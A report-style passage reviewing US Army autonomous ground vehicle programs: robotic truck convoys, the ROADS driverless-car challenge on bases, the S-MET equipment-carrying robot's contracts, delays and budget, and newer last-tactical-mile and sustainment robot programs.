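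The closest thing to a public trial took place on May 9, 2024, during an exercise in Saudi Arabia. *Autonomous Vehicles Showcase U.S. Army Innovation at Native Fury 2024* (Black, 2024) describes soldiers taking robotic PLS trucks along Saudi highways, using a system that let one crewed vehicle lead up to three followers. First Lieutenant Jake Schindler, the convoy commander, said the system's biggest value was maintaining throughput without demanding more of its operators. But the account gives no tonnage, trip times or hours of operation, and no comparison with ordinary trucks. It also doesn't name the kit's maker, so the drive can't count as a test of Carnegie's system or its rivals'.

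Schindler added that the trucks enhance the work of drivers but do not replace them, a weaker claim than Donahue's. The Army could test these claims by having one company haul the same loads over the same roads, first driving manually and then using the kits, and comparing the tons delivered. It has published no such comparison. For now, 50 percent is better read as an upper limit under favorable conditions than as a forecast.

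### Commercial self-driving cars on Army bases

In November 2026 the Army began trying out a different kind of driverless vehicle. The Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS) challenge offers companies up to $30 million in prizes for putting self-driving technology into ordinary cars, vans and pickups on military bases. The Pentagon owns more than 150,000 such vehicles, and most of them stand idle for 22 or 23 hours a day, according to the rules in Defense Innovation Unit's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)*. Alex Miller, technology adviser to the Army's chief of staff, said in Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and the Army Launch Driverless Cars Prize Challenge* (2026) that soldiers should spend less time "driving water and MREs around post". (MREs are packaged field rations.)

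Five teams reached the trial stage at Fort Benning, Georgia, and Fort Hood, Texas. One of them pairs Forterra with the robotaxi company May Mobility. According to Nieberg (2026), in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*, people at Fort Benning drive the vehicles along approved routes for the first few weeks, collecting data and video that the companies use to build maps. The software then drives with a safety driver on board, and a vehicle may run with no one on board only after that stage. The routes exclude the airfield, ammunition supply points and tactical compounds.

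Companies must already have Level 4 automation, as defined by the Society of Automotive Engineers, or be able to reach it within 12 to 24 months. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without a person ready to take over, but only in the conditions its makers designed it for. For ROADS, those conditions are paved roads and well-kept gravel or dirt roads, and vehicles need no off-road ability. A remote operator can help when a vehicle meets a situation it can't handle.

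These cars must do things that the Army's follower trucks could not. Military Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021) reported that the ExLF trucks could not stop at stop signs or make left turns on their own, because the driver in front dealt with traffic.

ROADS could also produce the kind of safety figures that the Army never released for ExLF. Under the rules, companies should minimize "disengagements", when the software stops driving or a person takes control, and increase the average distance between them. If five cars each drove 50 miles a day for 60 days, or 15,000 miles in all, without a safety-critical disengagement, statisticians could say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of such disengagements on those roads was below one per 5,000 miles. The trial can also measure how long it takes to prepare a new base, since companies have to keep that time short.

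That result would apply only to the roads and conditions in the trial. In war, a supply truck may face a washed-out track, a jammed satellite signal or a bridge that has collapsed since the last vehicle crossed, and more miles around Fort Benning would show little about how it would cope. Mapping is also far easier on a base than near an enemy, where the people who drive the route first would face the danger that driverless trucks are supposed to spare them. The ROADS approach may suit roads well behind the front that trucks use every day and soldiers can safely remap after damage. ATV-S trucks in waypoint mode would also follow a planned route, but it may be one that nobody has driven recently, planned only as points on a map.

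## S-MET: a robot that carries infantry equipment, 2017 to 2026

S-MET has progressed further than either truck program. The Army ordered hundreds of these robots and received the first ones in 2022. One reason is that a soldier on foot drives the robot, so it relies very little on its software.

### The vehicle and its driver

The first version, Increment I, is an eight-wheeled hybrid-electric vehicle made by General Dynamics Land Systems. A soldier steers it with a one-handed remote control, according to MilitaryLeak. *PEO CS&CSS throws experimentation into the mix to speed acquisition* (Schubel and Hanson, 2018) lists the basic demands of the Army's directed requirement of April 2017. The vehicle had to carry up to 1,000 pounds, cover 60 miles within 72 hours, run silently, and supply 3 kilowatts of electricity when parked or 1 kilowatt while moving.

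Keller (2022), in *Soldiers are finally getting a 'robotic mule'*, quotes Captain Hanson describing a typical load as nine rucksacks, six boxes of field rations and four water cans. Keller gives the vehicle's speed as 8 miles an hour. At that speed, the 60 miles it is required to cover over three days would take seven and a half hours of driving.

The robot's three kilowatts of electricity, roughly what two household space heaters use, is for charging batteries and running equipment in the field. According to Shephard's *US Army adjusts SMET robot concept*, the Army started the program to fill two "high risk gaps" in its infantry brigades, the weight soldiers carry and energy supply.

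The vehicle doesn't choose its own route or speed. The Army describes it as "radio-controlled", for example in Tricomo (2024), *Army Announces Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport Inc. II Contract Awards*, although MilitaryLeak calls it "autonomous" and Keller calls the General Dynamics design behind it "semi-autonomous". The Army's basic requirements didn't include obstacle detection, route-finding or following. In 2020 the Army was asking companies about "enhanced autonomy" as a separate payload to add later, according to Kimmons (2020), *Small robotic mule, other unmanned ground systems on the horizon*.

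Because the operator walks near the robot, the Army avoids most of the problems of driving from a screen. But one soldier has to watch the robot as well as the surroundings, and the robot can't go anywhere too dangerous for the soldier steering it.

By the time S-MET was reaching units, similar vehicles could already do more than S-MET. In December 2023, Marines and Army researchers spent two weeks in Hawaii testing the Arion-SMET, a six-wheeled electric carrier from the South Korean company Hanwha. *Marines test robotic mule that could carry weapons, sensors* (South, 2024) reports that they drove it by remote control, had it follow a soldier, and tried waypoint navigation. The article gives no figures on how well each mode worked.

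### Eighty vehicles in two divisions

In January 2017, S-MET's managers took a conventional development plan to an Army requirements board, which told them to "get it done faster and cheaper", much as the Army's chief told the leader-follower team that year. The managers asked companies for proposals six weeks after the directed requirement, and ten suppliers brought vehicles to Fort Benning that September. The vehicles spent five days driving off-road, crossing gaps, fording water and climbing slopes. The evaluators then took a week to choose four designs, from General Dynamics, HDT, Polaris and Howe & Howe, whose vehicle was the only one of the four with tracks.

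Each of the four companies built 20 vehicles for a longer trial. The Army kept four of each design for safety tests, checks of the manuals and training, according to *Robotic 'mules' set to modernize infantry brigade combat teams* (Higgins and Manganaro, 2019). The other 64 were for infantry brigades of the 10th Mountain and 101st Airborne Divisions, which began receiving them in late 2018. The Army shortened the planned 12-month trial to seven months, or six by Kimmons' account. Soldiers used the vehicles in training at their home bases and in combat exercises at Fort Polk.

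The trial showed that the vehicles could meet the targets for load, distance and power, according to Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Bodenhamer, the product manager. Colonel Christopher Barnwell, who directed field experiments for an Army modernization command, said soldiers' feedback led the Army to seek more carrying capacity, better mobility and less noise. Noise is a serious fault in a vehicle that travels with a foot patrol, because an enemy may hear it before seeing anyone. Soldiers also prompted work on new ways to use the robot to evacuate casualties and lay smoke.

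These findings are limited for a trial of this size. The Army has not published a comparison of the four designs, soldiers' opinions of the speed or controls, or figures on how often vehicles broke down, got stuck or lost their radio link. It mentioned reliability only later, in the list of improvements it wanted in the next version.

The Army changed "Squad" in the name to "Small" around the time of the trial. Shephard attributes the change to "a huge lesson learned" in the program. The lesson was probably that one squad was the wrong unit to plan around. When the Army chose a winner in 2019, it described the robot as equipment for infantry battalions. In its fiscal 2023 budget request, quoted by Keller, the Army assigned the robot to infantry and engineer platoons. According to Tricomo, bomb-disposal units and the brigades that advise foreign forces were also to receive it.

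### One purchase, awarded twice

In late 2019 the Army chose General Dynamics to build 624 vehicles for $162.4 million. Timothy Goddette, the senior official responsible, said the Army had reached this point in two and a half years, and that the normal process might have taken five.

Textron, the parent company of Howe & Howe, protested the contract on the grounds that General Dynamics had significantly changed its design after soldiers evaluated it, according to MilitaryLeak. The protest succeeded, and the Army ended the contract. It invited the four original competitors to bid again in February 2020 and received three bids. On July 15 it chose General Dynamics again, for $249 million, according to Shephard's *US Army awards General Dynamics Land Systems S-MET development contract*.

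The dispute exposed a tension in the Army's method. Schubel and Hanson had described one strength of the trial as letting companies keep improving their vehicles while soldiers used them. But the more a company changes its vehicle in response to the trial, the less the Army learns from the trial about the vehicle it finally buys.

| Step | Army's plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Production contract | Late 2019 | July 2020, after the protest |
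| First vehicles | January to March 2021 | 16 delivered around the start of November 2022 |
| Full 624 vehicles with soldiers | January to March 2024 | No published count |

The first delivery came about 20 months later than planned. The protest accounts for at most eight or nine of those months, the time between the two awards. The delivery came five and a half years after the directed requirement, although the program did not have to develop self-driving software and started from an existing company design.

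Dividing each contract's value by 624 gives about $260,000 per vehicle in 2019 and $399,000 in 2020. The second contract may cover more support or more vehicles, so this doesn't prove that the price rose by half. South reported in February 2024 that General Dynamics was on track to deliver 675 vehicles by that October, which would lower the 2020 figure to about $369,000.

It is unclear how many of those 675 vehicles the company delivered or how many the Army issued to units. The last firm purchase figure, from Keller, is 409 vehicles ordered by November 2022. HigherGov gives an overall S-MET objective of 2,819 vehicles. Subtracting the 2,195 planned for Increment II leaves 624, the Army's original number for the first version, so the Army still appears to use that number.

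In December 2023, Army testers simulated the impact of an airdrop on Increment I vehicles, since airborne units would need them to survive a parachute landing. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division were using the vehicles by September 2024, and a reconnaissance company of the 25th Infantry Division took one to an exercise in Hawaii that October. But units have not published how much weight the robots took off soldiers in practice, how often they were broken, or whether patrols chose to bring them.

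### Increment II: twice the load, still no driver's brain

The Army's plans for Increment II offer the best clue to what soldiers found wrong with the first version. According to Tricomo, soldiers identified the following improvements while evaluating and operating the robot:

- more electrical power for drones and communications equipment
- less noise
- a wireless mesh network for soldiers on foot, in which each radio can relay signals for the others
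- better reliability
- charging from power grids anywhere in the world
- an open design that is cheaper to upgrade

The Army also wanted to double the payload to 2,000 pounds. Soldiers had complained about noise and capacity in the 2018–2019 trial, and Increment I had not resolved either problem. None of the improvements would make the vehicle drive itself, although an open design would make it easier to add self-driving software later.

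In September 2024 the Army awarded agreements worth a combined $22 million to American Rheinmetall and HDT for eight prototypes each. Breaking Defense's *Rheinmetall, HDT win Army S-MET Increment II downselect* reports that the losing bidders included General Dynamics and a team of Hanwha and the defense technology company Anduril. Defense Daily's *Rheinmetall Working With Textron Systems For Army’s S-MET Inc. II Prototype Effort* reports that Textron returned to the program as Rheinmetall's partner. The Army planned to choose one company in late fiscal 2027 and buy up to 2,195 vehicles.

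The Army then moved the testing up. Defense Daily's *Army Accelerates S-MET Inc. II Timeline, Will Begin Testing Prototypes This Spring* quotes Colonel Ken Bernier, the project manager, as saying the prototypes would go to a unit for evaluation in the spring, apparently of 2026. That April, soldiers of the 101st Airborne used HDT's six-wheeled Hunter Wolf to carry cargo in an exercise at Fort Polk. They also used one mounted with a remotely operated machine gun. The exercise was probably part of the evaluation, but the Army has published no test results.

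An Army photo caption in Task & Purpose's *The Army wants an unmanned ground vehicle to evacuate wounded* describes the Hunter Wolf as "selected" for S-MET. This most likely refers to the 2024 prototype agreement, because the Army does not appear to have announced a production winner.

### Where the money went

The Army's fiscal 2026 budget request makes S-MET's future harder to follow. The procurement line that S-MET shares with ATV-S fell from $67.5 million in fiscal 2025 to $0.5 million, according to HigherGov. The line peaked at $166.1 million in fiscal 2021.

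Two things other than cancellation could explain the cut of more than 99 percent. The Army had planned to finish fielding Increment I in 2024 and did not expect a production contract for Increment II until late fiscal 2027, so it had little reason to buy S-METs in 2026. The budget line also used to pay for a small reconnaissance drone, which the Army moved to another line that year.

The Army paid for Increment II prototypes in fiscal 2025 under S-MET's own project heading, then moved future development to a general heading called Robotics Architecture, according to HigherGov's *Ground Robotics*. The wider Ground Robotics account grew from $28.4 million to a requested $227 million. Most of the request was for Robotics Architecture, which covers robots for infantry, armor, engineer and supply units, along with their shared software and standards. The total doesn't show how much, if anything,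 the Army set aside for S-MET.

These figures stop at the fiscal 2026 request, and the fiscal 2027 budget may have changed the program's position. Around April 2026, the Army had recently completed a study of the requirements for Increment II, according to Army Times' *US Army seeks ‘last mile’ robot for medevac and resupply*. The study could mean that the Army was preparing to buy the vehicle or reconsidering what it wanted. The Army has not announced a cancellation.

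### Newer robots for the same job

In April 2026 the Army asked companies for a robot to cross the "last tactical mile", the ground between support units and the front line, where drones can watch and attack anything that moves. The request became the Infantry Last Tactical Mile program, for which the Army selected six companies in August (John, 2026, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*). By the end of that month it had also selected five companies for Project SUSTAINMENT, to develop a larger supply vehicle (Molinelli, 2026, *US Army selects 5 for Project SUSTAINMENT*). American Rheinmetall and HDT, the two remaining competitors for Increment II, are in both programs.

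| Program | The vehicle's job | Companies | Evaluation with a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MET Increment II | Carry equipment for soldiers on foot | 2, with eight prototypes each | Planned for spring 2026 |
| Infantry Last Tactical Mile | Take supplies to the front line and bring wounded soldiers back | 6, with four prototypes each | Early 2027 |
| Project SUSTAINMENT | Take larger loads close to the front line | 5, on 18-month contracts | January to March 2027 |

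Infantry Last Tactical Mile requires much more autonomy than S-MET does. According to Army Times, the vehicle must be capable of teleoperation, autonomous navigation and communication beyond the operator's line of sight. It should drive on and off roads, including where GPS is unavailable, and keep its emissions low, even as it approaches the unit it is supplying.

These demands follow from the job, because a soldier who had to walk beside the robot would cross the same ground the Army wants to keep people off. Remote driving from farther back would protect that soldier, but it depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam or trace.

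The robot's mistakes are more serious when it carries wounded soldiers. It must move at least two of them without making their injuries worse, so it has to cross rough ground more carefully than it would with a load of water cans. If it stops because it misidentifies a bush as a wall, the patients may be unable to get out and walk or take over the controls.

It is less clear how capable the navigation has to be. DefenseScoop's *Army wants unmanned ground vehicle for 'last tactical mile'* (2026) reports that the notice gave no required payload or distance. "Autonomous navigation" could mean anything from following map points along a known track to finding a way across cratered fields. The 2027 evaluation may make this clearer if the Army publishes how often operators had to step in.

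Several companies start with an existing vehicle and add driving software. Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* (2026) describes Overland AI's entry as a modified Polaris off-road buggy and American Rheinmetall's as its Mission Master, a model it already supplies to the Marines. Forterra, which lost the truck-kit competition to Carnegie Robotics, is offering MESA, a Polaris utility vehicle that runs the company's AutoDrive software. Using an existing chassis should save development time, but it is little evidence that the software will work on the front line. The Army says the evaluation will help it decide on production.

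That decision could affect Increment II. A robot that can carry a platoon's supplies forward without an escort could probably also accompany soldiers under remote control. The Army expects to evaluate that robot months before it had planned to choose an S-MET winner. A simpler vehicle might still be cheaper and easier to repair, which would matter for an order of more than 2,000. The Army has not said whether it intends to buy both.

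Project SUSTAINMENT takes over an earlier plan for a medium-sized transport to fill the gap between S-MET and larger supply vehicles. According to Molinelli, the project's vehicles are to deliver supplies along high-risk routes close to the fighting, but not directly to the front line. Of the five companies involved, Carnegie Robotics is to supply sensors for perception and navigation, AM General works on the vehicle, and Stratom specializes in autonomous cargo handling. American Rheinmetall is contributing what the Army calls a "tactical autonomous architecture", and HDT is contributing modular robots.

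The Army wants these vehicles to take soldiers off the delivery routes, so an operator can't walk alongside. It has not said publicly how software and a remote operator should divide the driving. American Rheinmetall's team includes Forterra for autonomy and Primordial Labs for a system that lets soldiers direct the vehicle hands-free by radio. Directing a vehicle this way leaves much more to the software than S-MET's remote control does.

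The Army also plans to test supply robots in the cold at an event at Camp Ripley, Minnesota, according to *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic* (Peck, December 2026). Low temperatures reduce the energy a battery can deliver, which could cut both a robot's range and the power left for soldiers' equipment. Snow can also hide ditches and the edges of a track, so a robot that drives itself may have more trouble in snow than one with a soldier walking beside it.
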